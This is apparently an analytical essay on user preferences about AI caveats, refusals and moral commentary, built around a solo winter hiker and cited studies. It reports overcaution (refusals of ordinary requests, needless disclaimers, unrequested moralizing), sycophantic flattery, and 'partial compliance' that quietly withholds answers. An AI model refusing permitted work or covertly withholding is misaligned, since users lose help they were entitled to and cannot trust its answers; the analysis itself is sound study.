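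Tsai's critics disagree about what can make offering reasons wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that offering reasons can be objectionable, but holds that this is because it goes against the person's will. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the hiker has asked the assistant to stop. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry to improve their beliefs.

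Dworkin's view is more convincing for one accurate warning to a stranger, and Tsai's is more convincing for warnings that continue after the hiker has dealt with them. The same sentence about avalanches could be considerate in the first answer and patronizing in the fourth. Consent also matters, because a hiker who asks "What could go wrong?" has invited the warnings and can't easily call them paternalistic.

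### When a caveat is worth adding

Even a caveat that wrongs nobody takes time to read. Let q be the chance that it changes the reader's decision for the better, h the harm the reader then avoids, and c the cost of reading it. The caveat is worth adding when

q × h > c

The assertion threshold depends on how likely a claim is to be true, but this rule applies even when the assistant is certain.

Suppose h is 100 and c is 1, so the caveat is worth including when q is above 0.01. A novice hiker may never have heard of the avalanche bulletin, which might make q 0.02. The expected benefit is then 2, which is more than c, so the assistant should mention the bulletin. For an expert who checks it every morning, q might be 0.001 and the benefit only 0.1, so the assistant should leave it out. The recommendations differ only because of what each hiker already knows, so the two may have identical values.

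With q still at 0.02, people may disagree about how much the harm should count. Some may think a risk an adult freely accepts should count for less than a risk imposed on them. Others may think the assistant should not weigh it at all. A weight w on the avoided harm represents these views, and the condition becomes w × q × h > c.

| Hiker | q | w | Benefit (w × q × h) | Cost | Add the caveat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
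| Novice, counts the harm in full | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Expert, counts the harm in full | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Novice, discounts risks freely taken | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Novice, says it isn't the assistant's business | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The last three hikers would all choose the answer without the caveat, but they would respond differently to changes in the example. Teaching the novices about avalanches would lower their q without changing their views, whereas describing a danger unknown to the expert would raise the expert's q. Raising h to 500 would lead the discounting novice to choose the answer with the caveat, since the benefit would then be 2.5, but no value of h would change the choice of someone whose w is zero. That person might still want to hear about the danger as a fact relevant to the decision, and object only if the assistant used it to steer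 them.

The cost c can also include more than time. It is higher for a hiker who finds a warning insulting than for one who merely finds it long, and in either case it could outweigh the benefit. For the first hiker, c itself depends on a view about how an assistant should treat people.

A legal disclaimer protects the company but takes users time to read, so a company that considered only its own interests would add too many. It might also put them in the wrong places. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the 2022 model added disclaimers to 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about drug safety and interactions, where mistakes can also be dangerous.

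A caveat can still be valuable when q is small if the harm is great enough. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* notes that only a minority of people searching online about suicide call a crisis line when they see its details. If h is 10,000, a caveat that helps one reader in a thousand has an expected benefit of 10.

### How people respond to AI warnings

Experiments on AI disclaimers give some idea of how large q might be. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in pictures of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.

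On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice followed wrong advice 56 percent of the time without the reminder and 44 percent of the time with it. The reminder didn't make them more reluctant to follow correct advice, and the ratio of good to bad reliance rose from 1.17 to 1.62. But their final accuracy wasn't clearly higher, and the reminder didn't clearly improve how people relied on advice about the jars.

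The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half the time. A 12-point drop in how often people followed wrong advice therefore improved about 6 decisions in 100, which would make q roughly 0.06. If an assistant were wrong only one time in twenty, the same drop would give a q of 0.006. With h at 100 and c at 1, the reminder would be worth adding in the first case but not in the second. Even these values of q may be too high, because the researchers expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer they see every day.

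Warnings can also change what people think of an assistant without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their side as justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. This second group trusted the chatbot slightly less, considered it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologize or make amends.

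Both experiments tested warnings about the adviser. A warning about the snow might have more effect than "I may be wrong", because it gives the hiker something specific to check.

People are also poor judges of how much a disclaimer affects them. In an exploratory survey for *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate a disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Some participants took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is, but it is another reason a rater might prefer an answer with a caveat.

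Repeated referrals can annoy people who came for help. One person in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI during a mental health crisis, was frustrated that the assistant "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The person went to sleep without calling.

The people Tang and colleagues interviewed had mixed reactions to referrals. One mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and got a disclaimer about medical advice and a suggestion to speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he obviously knew he could see one. Another was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. A rating collected at the time would have recorded only his anger. A third participant worried that calling a crisis line without needing it could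 bring the police to her door. The referral might therefore harm her, a possibility the simple model omits because it counts only changes for the better. The professionals generally supported referrals despite these drawbacks because they considered a model's answers too unpredictable for a crisis.

### What patients want to know and to decide

Medical researchers have studied the wish for control in far larger samples. *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* (Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer, 2020) analysed surveys from 13,902 admissions to a Chicago hospital. In 71.1 percent of them, the patient preferred to leave medical decisions to the doctor. The figure was 78 percent among patients who hadn't finished high school and 58 percent among those with graduate education. Education is only a rough stand-in for expertise, but the pattern fits the idea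 that people who feel able to judge for themselves are less willing to let someone else decide.

Patients who firmly rejected this arrangement were about twice as likely to be dissatisfied with their care overall as those who firmly preferred it (14.2 percent against 7.3 percent). Patients stated their preference near the start of their stay, so their later treatment is unlikely to explain that preference. Those who rejected the arrangement may have expected more from their doctors, or bad experiences in the past may have made them both less trusting and more eager to decide.

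The size of the majority depends on whom researchers ask and how. In *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment*, 60.2 percent of 304 patients with high blood pressure preferred a passive role. But in *Exploring Patient Preferences Related to Shared Decision-Making in Chronic Disease Management*, 74.2 percent of 409 Saudi outpatients strongly preferred to be involved. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that most patients wanted to share decisions with their doctor. Patients were more likely to prefer a passive role when the question was general than when it concerned a specific treatment. Someone who tells a developer "I don't need to be in charge" might feel otherwise about a specific decision, such as whether to have an operation.

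*Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* notes from earlier research that patients vary less in whether they want information than in whether they want to decide. In *Kusankha Pamodzi*, a small study of cancer patients in Malawi, 94 percent definitely wanted to know how likely their treatment was to cure them and whether their life was at risk, but only 6 percent wanted to make the main decisions themselves. *Shared decision making in surgery*, a review, describes patients considering spine surgery who wanted detailed information about the operation but preferred the surgeon to make the final decision. Some breast cancer patients wanted guidance because they didn't trust their own judgment, but being able to refuse a recommendation made them feel the decision was partly theirs.

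Assistants often combine information and control in one caveat. "The slope below the crest avalanches after wind" informs the hiker, while "Ask a guide whether you should go" suggests that someone else should judge. Many of these patients would probably welcome both kinds of sentence. A hiker who objects to being steered might want the first and resent the second. A setting that simply reduced caveats would remove the information along with the referral.

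The comparison has limits, because a patient who defers to a doctor relies on someone who has examined them and is answerable for the result. An assistant has not seen the hiker or the snow. A person could reasonably let a surgeon decide about their spine and still want an assistant to give them the facts and let them decide.

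## Tolerance for refusals

Refusal is the hardest of the five features to call a matter of style. A hiker who dislikes caveats can skip them and still use the route, but one who is told "I can't help plan a solo winter climb" gets no route, however polite the wording. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as gatekeepers that embed moral and ethical judgments. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) notes that views about which requests to refuse can vary with culture, law and personal outlook. Some complaints about refusals, however, are only about how they are worded.

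### Whether, how much and in what words

An assistant that receives the hiker's question has to decide whether to refuse and, if so, how much to hold back. It could withhold everything, describe the ridge without saying when to go, or explain winter climbing in general without mentioning the ridge. It also has to choose between a bare "no", an apology and an explanation.

People can differ over whether an assistant should refuse, how much it should refuse, and how it should word the refusal. One hiker might accept that an assistant shouldn't plan a solo winter climb of a ridge but be annoyed that it won't describe the ridge either. Another might think the assistant shouldn't refuse at all, but still prefer a short refusal to a lecture.

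A yes-or-no label doesn't capture most of the variation among refusals. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, set out to sort responses into refusals and acceptances. After reading more than 2,000 responses, the researchers concluded that they formed a continuum. They used eight categories, then merged them back into two because some were too rare for a classifier to learn.

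The wording of refusals also varies widely between models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models gave ethical reasons in 70 percent of their refusals and no reason in 23 percent. They rarely cited company policy or their own inability, and they did little to soften the message. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals.

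### When refusing does less harm than helping

Deciding whether to refuse is hard partly because the assistant doesn't know what each person intends. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Most people who ask may want their own family's messages back, but a few who ask in the same words may want to expose somebody else's private conversations.

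Let m be the share of people asking who would use the answer to do harm, H the harm each of them would cause with it, and B the benefit to each of the others. Helping everyone causes an average harm of m × H per request. Refusing everyone loses an average benefit of (1 − m) × B. A provider that wants the smaller loss should refuse when

m × H > (1 − m) × B

With m at 0.01 and B at 1, the right-hand side is 0.99. If H is 200, the left-hand side is 2 and the provider should refuse. If H is 50, the left-hand side is 0.5 and the provider should help.

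Three people might think about the deleted messages as follows, with B at 1 for all of them.

| View | m | H | Harm from helping | Benefit lost by refusing | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people snoop, and it is very bad | 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 0.99 | Refusal |
| Hardly anyone snoops, but it is very bad | 0.002 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.998 | Help |
| Some people snoop, but it is less bad | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Help |

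The last two would vote the same way for different reasons. One vote depends on a belief about who asks, and good evidence that m is 0.01 would change it. The other person already accepts that figure but gives a breach of privacy less weight against the benefit to everyone else, which is a value judgment. A disagreement about H can also be factual, because H should count only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If a snoop could find the same instructions in the phone's manual, H is small however bad snooping is.

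The formula compares only a full answer with a full refusal. Suppose a partial answer kept half the benefit and a tenth of the harm. With m at 0.01 and H at 200, it would produce an average gain of 0.295 per request, compared with zero for refusing and a loss of 1.01 for a full answer. A person can therefore consistently object to both a flat refusal and a full answer. With H at 50, the full answer would be best, with a gain of 0.49 compared with 0.445 for the partial answer.

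Some people would reject the calculation itself. They might think an assistant should never help a stalker, however many others benefit, or that ninety-nine innocent people shouldn't be refused an answer because one other person would misuse it. These views are values too, but no choice of m or H represents them.

### Risk to oneself and risk to others

Refusing to explain how to recover messages from someone else's phone protects the phone's owner, who isn't part of the conversation. Under Dworkin's conditions, this refusal isn't paternalistic, because it isn't meant to benefit the person asking. Refusing to plan the hiker's climb is paternalistic if the reason is the hiker's own safety, but not if the reason is fear of a lawsuit, as it is with some caveats.

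One defense of an assistant's refusal is that declining to help isn't interference, just as a mountain guide who turns down a client leaves the client free to go anyway. This defense is fair if the guide just doesn't want the job, but it is weaker if the guide refuses in order to keep the client off the mountain, because the guide is then trying to steer a decision that belongs to the client.

For the hiker, m in the refusal formula becomes the share of hikers who would get hurt and H the harm to themselves, because nobody is misusing the answer against someone else. People who think adults may take their own risks would give that harm little or no weight, as some did with caveats, but they could still count the harm to a phone's owner in full.

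| Reason for disliking refusals | Refusal to plan the climb | Refusal to explain message recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Adults may take their own risks | Objects | May accept it |
| Few people would misuse the answer against others | Has no bearing | Objects |
| People should have information whatever they do with it | Objects | Objects |

Someone who dislikes both refusals may have one reason, such as the last one in the table, or two unrelated ones. A hiker could object to the first refusal because of autonomy and to the second because snooping seems rare. Evidence that snooping is common would change the second objection but not the first. A single score for refusal tolerance would combine the two objections, and a developer who used it to reduce refusals for this hiker would also remove a protection for other people.

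### The form of a refusal and the motive for asking

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the form of a refusal matters compared with the motive behind the request. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each person used four chatbots, which covered dangerous or sensitive subjects, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions, and the researchers assigned a harmless motive to one and a harmful motive to the other. A person who asked how vaccines work, for example, might play a medical student or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

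One group received full answers when the motive was harmless and refusals when it was harmful, and the other group received the reverse. Everyone saw each of four kinds of refusal once and rated every response on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 evaluations. The table shows how far each kind of refusal scored below a full answer.

| Response | What it does | Seemed to comply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent |
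|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | −4.18 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −3.39 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | −3.13 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 |
| Partial compliance | Gives only general information, without saying so | −1.34 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 |

People preferred full answers regardless of the motive they were role-playing. Among the refusals, partial compliance did best, lowering satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The kind of response explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while motive alone explained 0.04 percent. The researchers conclude that developers should shift their focus from detecting harmful intent to writing thoughtful refusals, though they add that detecting intent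 still helps.

This conclusion treats partial compliance as a form of refusal, but partial compliance also gives people more of what they asked for, as the ratings for compliance show. The study's closest test of wording alone is the comparison between direct and explained refusals, since neither answers the question. Compared with a direct refusal, an explained one raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, while partial compliance raised it by 2.04. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also found that explanations raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals, from 1.23 to 1.91, but people were still more satisfied with answers the AI had made up than with refusals.

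Partial compliance also conceals the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't mention leaving anything out. Yet participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons. A hiker given a vague paragraph about winter ridges may not realize that the assistant is withholding the route, and so may not look for it elsewhere. Anyone who objects to paternalism because it replaces the user's judgment with the assistant's has more reason to object to partial compliance than to an open refusal.

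Like partial compliance, redirection offers related information, but it also includes an explicit refusal. It scored 1.33 points lower on satisfaction than partial compliance. People may have disliked the refusal, or the information may have been less useful. Comparing two responses that give the same information, where only one states that something was left out, would distinguish between these explanations.

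Motive probably matters more than the 0.04 percent suggests. A harmful motive could make a refusal seem more appropriate and a full answer less so, and the two effects would largely cancel out in an average over all responses. The paper's more detailed regression shows roughly this pattern when its terms are added up. People rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when the motive was harmful, and a full answer about 0.3 points less. The paper interprets individual terms of this regression as showing that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals. But those terms can't be interpreted separately, because within each group the motive completely determined whether the chatbot refused.

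The questions were also designed to sound innocent. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and a refusal to answer it would baffle most people, whatever motive they were role-playing. Motive might matter more if the request were plainly dangerous. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants stayed in role. The results are good evidence that refusing an ordinary question annoys people, but weaker evidence that better wording would prevent that annoyance.

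Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance on their own, and that reward models often scored it lowest of all the refusals. They see this as a gap between training and what users want. A developer who values openness might prefer the reward models' ranking.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena votes

Participants in that experiment acted out a role, but visitors to Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) vote on answers to their own requests. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from the site, each with a single prompt and two responses. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, such as a model saying it can't access today's gold price.

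| Response | Win rate | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | Not applicable |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Even ordinary answers won only 36 percent of the time, because voters could also declare a tie. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for features such as length, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Refusals also had low win rates in other LMArena data.

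Pasch suggests that ethical refusals may do worse because people hear them as a judgment on their motives. The other model's answer could also matter. If neither model has access to today's gold price, a response that acknowledges this loses little by comparison. But when one model refuses on ethical grounds, the other may have supplied exactly what the person wanted.

With the same adjustments, responses that raised an ethical concern but still tried to help lost 7 points, compared with 37 for ethical refusals. Voters apparently minded the missing answer much more than the mention of ethics.

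Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as potentially harmful, and 7 percent when it hadn't. The refusal formula predicts a difference in this direction, since flagged prompts should have a higher m or H, but the gap is small. About 70 percent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool hadn't flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer ethical refusals also did better, by 9 points for each standard deviation of length, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

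Arena users who vote on a refusal have just received it in response to their own request. They know why they wanted the answer, so they have little reason to consider how many other people would misuse it. The people whom the answer might harm don't get a vote. Arena votes therefore provide a good deal of evidence about B, the benefit that a refusal takes from the person asking, and much less about whether that person would support the same refusal as a general rule.

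*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses conversation logs to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and the study uses this variation to estimate the effect. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points and six showed no clear effect. A further message is an ambiguous sign of tolerance, because the user may have accepted the refusal and moved on to something else, or may be arguing with it.

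People with little tolerance for refusals may also choose models that refuse less. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates from LMArena votes that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more. This lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. The users who stay with a strict model could then be more tolerant than average, and their ratings would make its refusals look more acceptable than they are to people in general.

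### Politics, country and free speech

Surveys about general rules find much more support for limits than the votes would suggest. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important it was that an AI service has measures to prevent "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content". The average was 5.65 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany.

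Women rated these measures about half a point higher than men did. Support was also higher among people on the left than on the right, and among supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens than among supporters of other parties. These differences were modest, and average support was high in both countries.

People who supported free speech more strongly also supported safety measures slightly more, by 0.08 points for each step on the free-speech scale. The researchers had noted that the opposite might happen, since people who see free speech as a basic right often resist moderation on social media. They suggest that people may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech. These surveys therefore give developers little reason to assume that defenders of free speech want fewer refusals.

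A 2025 survey by the think tank The Future of Free Speech found majorities in favour of free speech in all 33 countries it covered. The think tank's executive director reports in an article for the American free-speech group FIRE that people around the world nonetheless want strict guardrails on what AI can create.

None of these surveys measured refusal tolerance directly. Respondents to a question about "harmful content" decide for themselves what is harmful, so two people could both answer 7 but disagree about whether content about a solo winter climb is harmful. A person can also consistently support a rule and dislike it when it blocks their own request.

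### Who meets refusals

Groups may also seem to differ in tolerance because assistants refuse them at different rates. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested requests for politically critical material, such as flyers and poems. On average, models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. A person who wants to criticize a restrictive government would therefore meet more refusals, and could complain more without being any less tolerant.

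The user's own politics can make a difference too. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the simulated user first revealed a view on a topic in small talk, then asked a direct question about it, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. The scripts were otherwise the same, so any differences in results between users came from the views they had revealed. The results for abortion were as follows:

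| System | Answers that refused | Whom it refused more often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | No difference |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Everyone except strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No difference |

The estimated gap between the most liberal and the most conservative users was roughly 12 percentage points for GPT and DeepSeek and 24 for Mistral. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The pattern depended on the topic. Claude refused 96 percent of the time on Catalan independence, whatever the user's view. Gemma took a position on climate change in a little over half of its answers to skeptics and in nearly all of its answers to other users.

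This audit defines "refusal" broadly. It includes laying out both sides of an issue without endorsing either, which many people would consider a good answer to a question about abortion. The results therefore show that some assistants give conservatives an opinion less often, not that they withhold facts from them. A user loses less when an assistant withholds an opinion than when it withholds a route, so a person could easily tolerate the first and not the second.

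People can also object to refusals because they are unequal, apart from any concern about risk or paternalism. A conservative who would accept an assistant that never gives opinions on abortion might resent one that gives them more readily to liberals. Preference data are unlikely to contain that complaint, because each user sees only their own conversation.

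## Moral commentary

An assistant can give the hiker the whole route and still call going alone selfish. A hiker who rejects that answer isn't complaining about a lack of help. The hiker may only dislike the extra reading, as with a caveat, but people can also disagree about whether the trip is selfish and whether an assistant should say so.

### Facts, verdicts and requested advice

"Rescuers have died on this route" is a factual warning. A hiker can check it against accident records, and can believe it and still decide to go. "It would be selfish to go" is moral commentary. It may rely on the same fact, but it adds a judgment that accident records can't settle, about how much the rescuers' safety should count against the hiker's wishes.

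The fact can matter morally too, since a hiker who had never thought about rescuers might stay at home after reading it. But the hiker draws that conclusion, whereas the verdict states it outright. Some sentences combine fact and verdict, such as "Going alone is reckless," which describes a danger and condemns a choice. "Responsible climbers take a partner" doesn't mention the hiker, but it clearly implies that going alone is irresponsible.

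The hiker might also ask, "My daughter is three. Is it selfish of me to go alone?" In that case "Yes, I think it is" answers the question. The judgment is the same as before, but the hiker has invited it. Asking whether one trip is selfish doesn't invite a judgment about whether they are a good parent.

### Two complaints in one word

People who dislike moral commentary often call it preachy. In 2025, Business Insider reported on guidelines for contractors who had to spot preachy answers. The definition of "preachy" included assuming bad intent and promoting unsolicited opinions, and an assistant can do both in a gentle tone. "I'm sure you love your family, so please think of them this time" is warm, but it implies that the hiker hasn't thought of them. A contractor who marks that answer down is applying a rule about how to treat people.

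Philosophers call a similar fault moralism. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Vaccarezza and Zuolo, 2025) traces it to two sources. In a relational failure, the critic assumes a role that isn't theirs, like a stranger who emails someone about how they treat their spouse. In a substantive failure, the judgment is mistaken because the critic gives moral considerations the wrong weight relative to others. Most everyday cases involve both. The paper subdivides substantive failures, giving four kinds of moralism in all.

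| Kind of moralism | Source | What an assistant might tell the hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Judging without the authority to judge | Relational | "You owe it to your partner to stay at home." |
| Bringing morality in where it doesn't apply | Substantive | "The crest is a more honorable choice than the gully." |
| Demanding too much | Substantive | "A good parent would give up climbing." |
| Allowing no exceptions | Substantive | "Climbing alone in winter is always wrong, whatever your experience." |

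Some Community Alignment annotators marked down advice about sustainability, possibly because the person had only asked what to wear.

Neither the word "preachy" nor a vote against a response shows whether the reader disagrees with the moral judgment or objects to the assistant making it. Suppose an assistant tells four hikers that going alone is selfish. The first agrees and doesn't mind hearing it. The second agrees but thinks it isn't the assistant's place to say so, because he answers to his family for it. The third is happy to be challenged but thinks the judgment is wrong, because the rescuers are volunteers who chose the work. The fourth rejects both the judgment and the assistant's right to make it.

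All but the first hiker would probably choose the answer without the comment, though they want different things. The second wants no verdict at all. The third might be pleased to read "There's nothing wrong with going alone", which is also a moral verdict. A reward model trained only on votes against "selfish" can't learn whether people want less judgment or more lenient judgment. To find out, researchers would have to include answers with a lenient verdict among the options.

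### Standing to criticize

The second hiker's complaint is that the assistant lacks standing, meaning it is not in a position to criticize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on blame quotes G. A. Cohen on the retort "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?" Cohen points out that a person who says this is denying the critic's right to make the criticism, without denying or accepting that it is sound. Common grounds for doing so are that the critic is hypocritical, complicit or meddling.

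On one account, hypocrites lose their standing to criticize others because their conduct shows that they aren't committed to the rule they invoke. An assistant has never left a family at home to go climbing, but it could fail in the same way if it called one hiker selfish and congratulated the next on an identical plan.

Complicity is a more serious problem. In one of Cohen's examples, a person answers a complicit critic with "you gave me the means to do it". An assistant that plans a user's trip and then calls it selfish invites this reply. Refusing to plan the trip would avoid the charge, but Arena voters minded refusals far more than ethical remarks.

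A critic meddles when the wrong is none of their business. The philosopher Linda Radzik describes three situations in which only certain people may criticize: when someone wrongs themselves, when the wrong occurs within a close relationship, and when an outsider's criticism would make it harder for the victim to find vindication. "You owe it to yourself to be careful" concerns the first situation, and "You're being unfair to your partner" concerns the second. The danger the hiker creates for volunteer rescuers doesn't clearly fit any of the three, so an assistant is more justified in mentioning the rescuers than in commenting on the hiker's relationship.

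Even a critic with standing needs enough evidence, and the criticism should be proportionate to the wrong. The assistant mentions the hiker's family without knowing whether the hiker has one or has already discussed the trip with them. Angela Smith adds that there may be no reason to further criticize people who already reproach themselves and are trying to change.

Some philosophers doubt that only some people have standing to criticize others. They think even hypocrites and meddlers may do so, and that "Who are you to say so?" can be a way of dodging the point. On this view, the hiker should consider whether the trip is selfish, no matter who raised the question.

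*Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* challenges the distinction with a different argument, that objections to a critic's standing are ultimately about the supposed wrong. A hiker who tells the assistant "That's none of your business" sounds as if he is objecting to the critic, but he may mean that an adult who accepts a risk wrongs nobody, which is a disagreement with the judgment.

People's words therefore won't always show which complaint they have, but asking whether they would accept the same remark from someone else can help. If the hiker would accept "It would be selfish to go" from their partner, the problem was probably the assistant's standing. If they would reject it from anyone, they probably disagree with the judgment. If they would accept it from a stranger on the trail but not from an assistant, they may object to moral judgments from AI in particular. The test is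 imperfect because the hiker may accept the remark from their partner only because the partner knows more about the family.

### When silence takes a side

A developer might conclude that an assistant should never volunteer a moral judgment. That seems reasonable for the hiker's original question, because describing a route doesn't imply that the trip is right, any more than selling a map does. *The Problem with Moralism* gives another reason for restraint. Moral criticism is valuable because it lets people take a stand against immoral behavior, and unwarranted criticism weakens its force. A hiker scolded for going alone may take the assistant less seriously when it objects to something worse, such as taking a novice along without warning them about the avalanches.

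Withholding moral comment is harder to defend as neutral once the user has raised a moral question. Suppose the hiker writes, "My partner says it's selfish to go. Help me explain why she's wrong." If the assistant writes the explanation without comment, it helps one side of an argument after hearing only that side. The hiker might reasonably reply that a writing tool is supposed to help users make their case. But the partner could say that the assistant took the hiker's side, especially if it added that the hiker's feelings were valid. Vaccarezza and Zuolo hold that each kind of moralism has an opposite failing that is just as bad, so an assistant can't avoid every mistake by never judging.

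People also ask assistants directly whether they were in the wrong. Fortune (2026) describes a Stanford-led study in the journal *Science* that compared popular assistants with people on a Reddit advice forum. One question was whether it had been OK to leave trash hanging on a tree branch. Someone who asks this is inviting a judgment, and an assistant that only reassures them is in effect judging that it was fine. The researchers warn of a perverse incentive, because the flattery that causes harm also keeps people engaged.

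Flattery can harm someone outside the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on real conflicts between people, in which participants who talked to flattering models became less willing to repair the relationship.

### How refusals judge the request

Assistants also pass judgment when they decline to help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on the same 200 harmful requests and found ethical reasons in 70 percent of refusals. The researchers checked GPT-5.5's labels against their own on a sample of 100, then used it to code the 3,200 responses in three layers.

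| Layer | What it records | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the model did what the user asked | Fully, partly or not at all |
| Reason | Why the model declined | No reason, inability, policy or ethics |
| Wording | How the model declined | Openly or by implication, with extras such as an apology, sympathy, an alternative or an explicit judgment |

The models declined 77 percent of the requests, and the researchers coded reasons and wording only for those responses.

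Refusals that cite policy and refusals that cite ethics place responsibility differently. "My guidelines don't let me plan solo winter climbs" attributes the limit to a company's rule, which the hiker can dislike without feeling judged. "Planning this would be irresponsible" attributes it to what the hiker wants, and the model implicitly endorses that judgment. Only 6 percent of refusals cited policy. People who doubt an assistant's standing to make moral judgments have a reason to prefer those refusals, since they don't judge the hiker's morals. Others may find them evasive, and the researchers describe them as avoiding responsibility.

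The ethics category includes refusals because something is illegal or could cause harm, and a model can give either reason without scolding anyone, so the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how often models lecture. A separate code, "negative stance", records whether the refusal explicitly presents the request as wrong. The researchers sorted the topics into five groups, and this code was least common for suicide and self-harm, where it appeared in about 40 percent of refusals.

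The self-harm result also shows how someone can share a moral judgment but object to the AI stating it. Almost everyone wants people not to hurt themselves, but the researchers point out that people with such urges may already feel ashamed, and that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. A person can agree with the refusal and the concern behind it, and still think it wrong to tell someone in distress that their request is unacceptable.

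Sympathetic responses can also seem judgmental. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyze them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they had thoughts of harming others. This counts as sympathy under the coding scheme, but the researchers argue that such concern can imply that the user is abnormal and feel as judgmental as open criticism. Few people would worry about offending someone who planned to stab a person, but a crime novelist asking the same question might resent the suggestion.

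Judgments that a model only implies are hard to identify. In the sample they checked, human reviewers found 20 refusals that presented an alternative as morally better than the original request. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tried as a second judge, recognized only 6 of these and labelled the other 14 as simply offering an alternative. "Consider a guided trip instead" is similarly ambiguous, because one hiker may take it as a suggestion and another as a reproach. Studies that use language models to detect moral commentary may therefore miss much of the judgment that users perceive.

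Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (*New Media & Society*), found that chatbots tend to open refusals with an apology and then turn to the user's morals, advising them on what is "important" and "not appropriate". Such words can make a disputed judgment look like a settled rule. If an assistant tells the hiker "It's important to respect the people who would have to rescue you", it assumes that going alone is disrespectful, which is the point in dispute, but states only a principle that the hiker can hardly reject.

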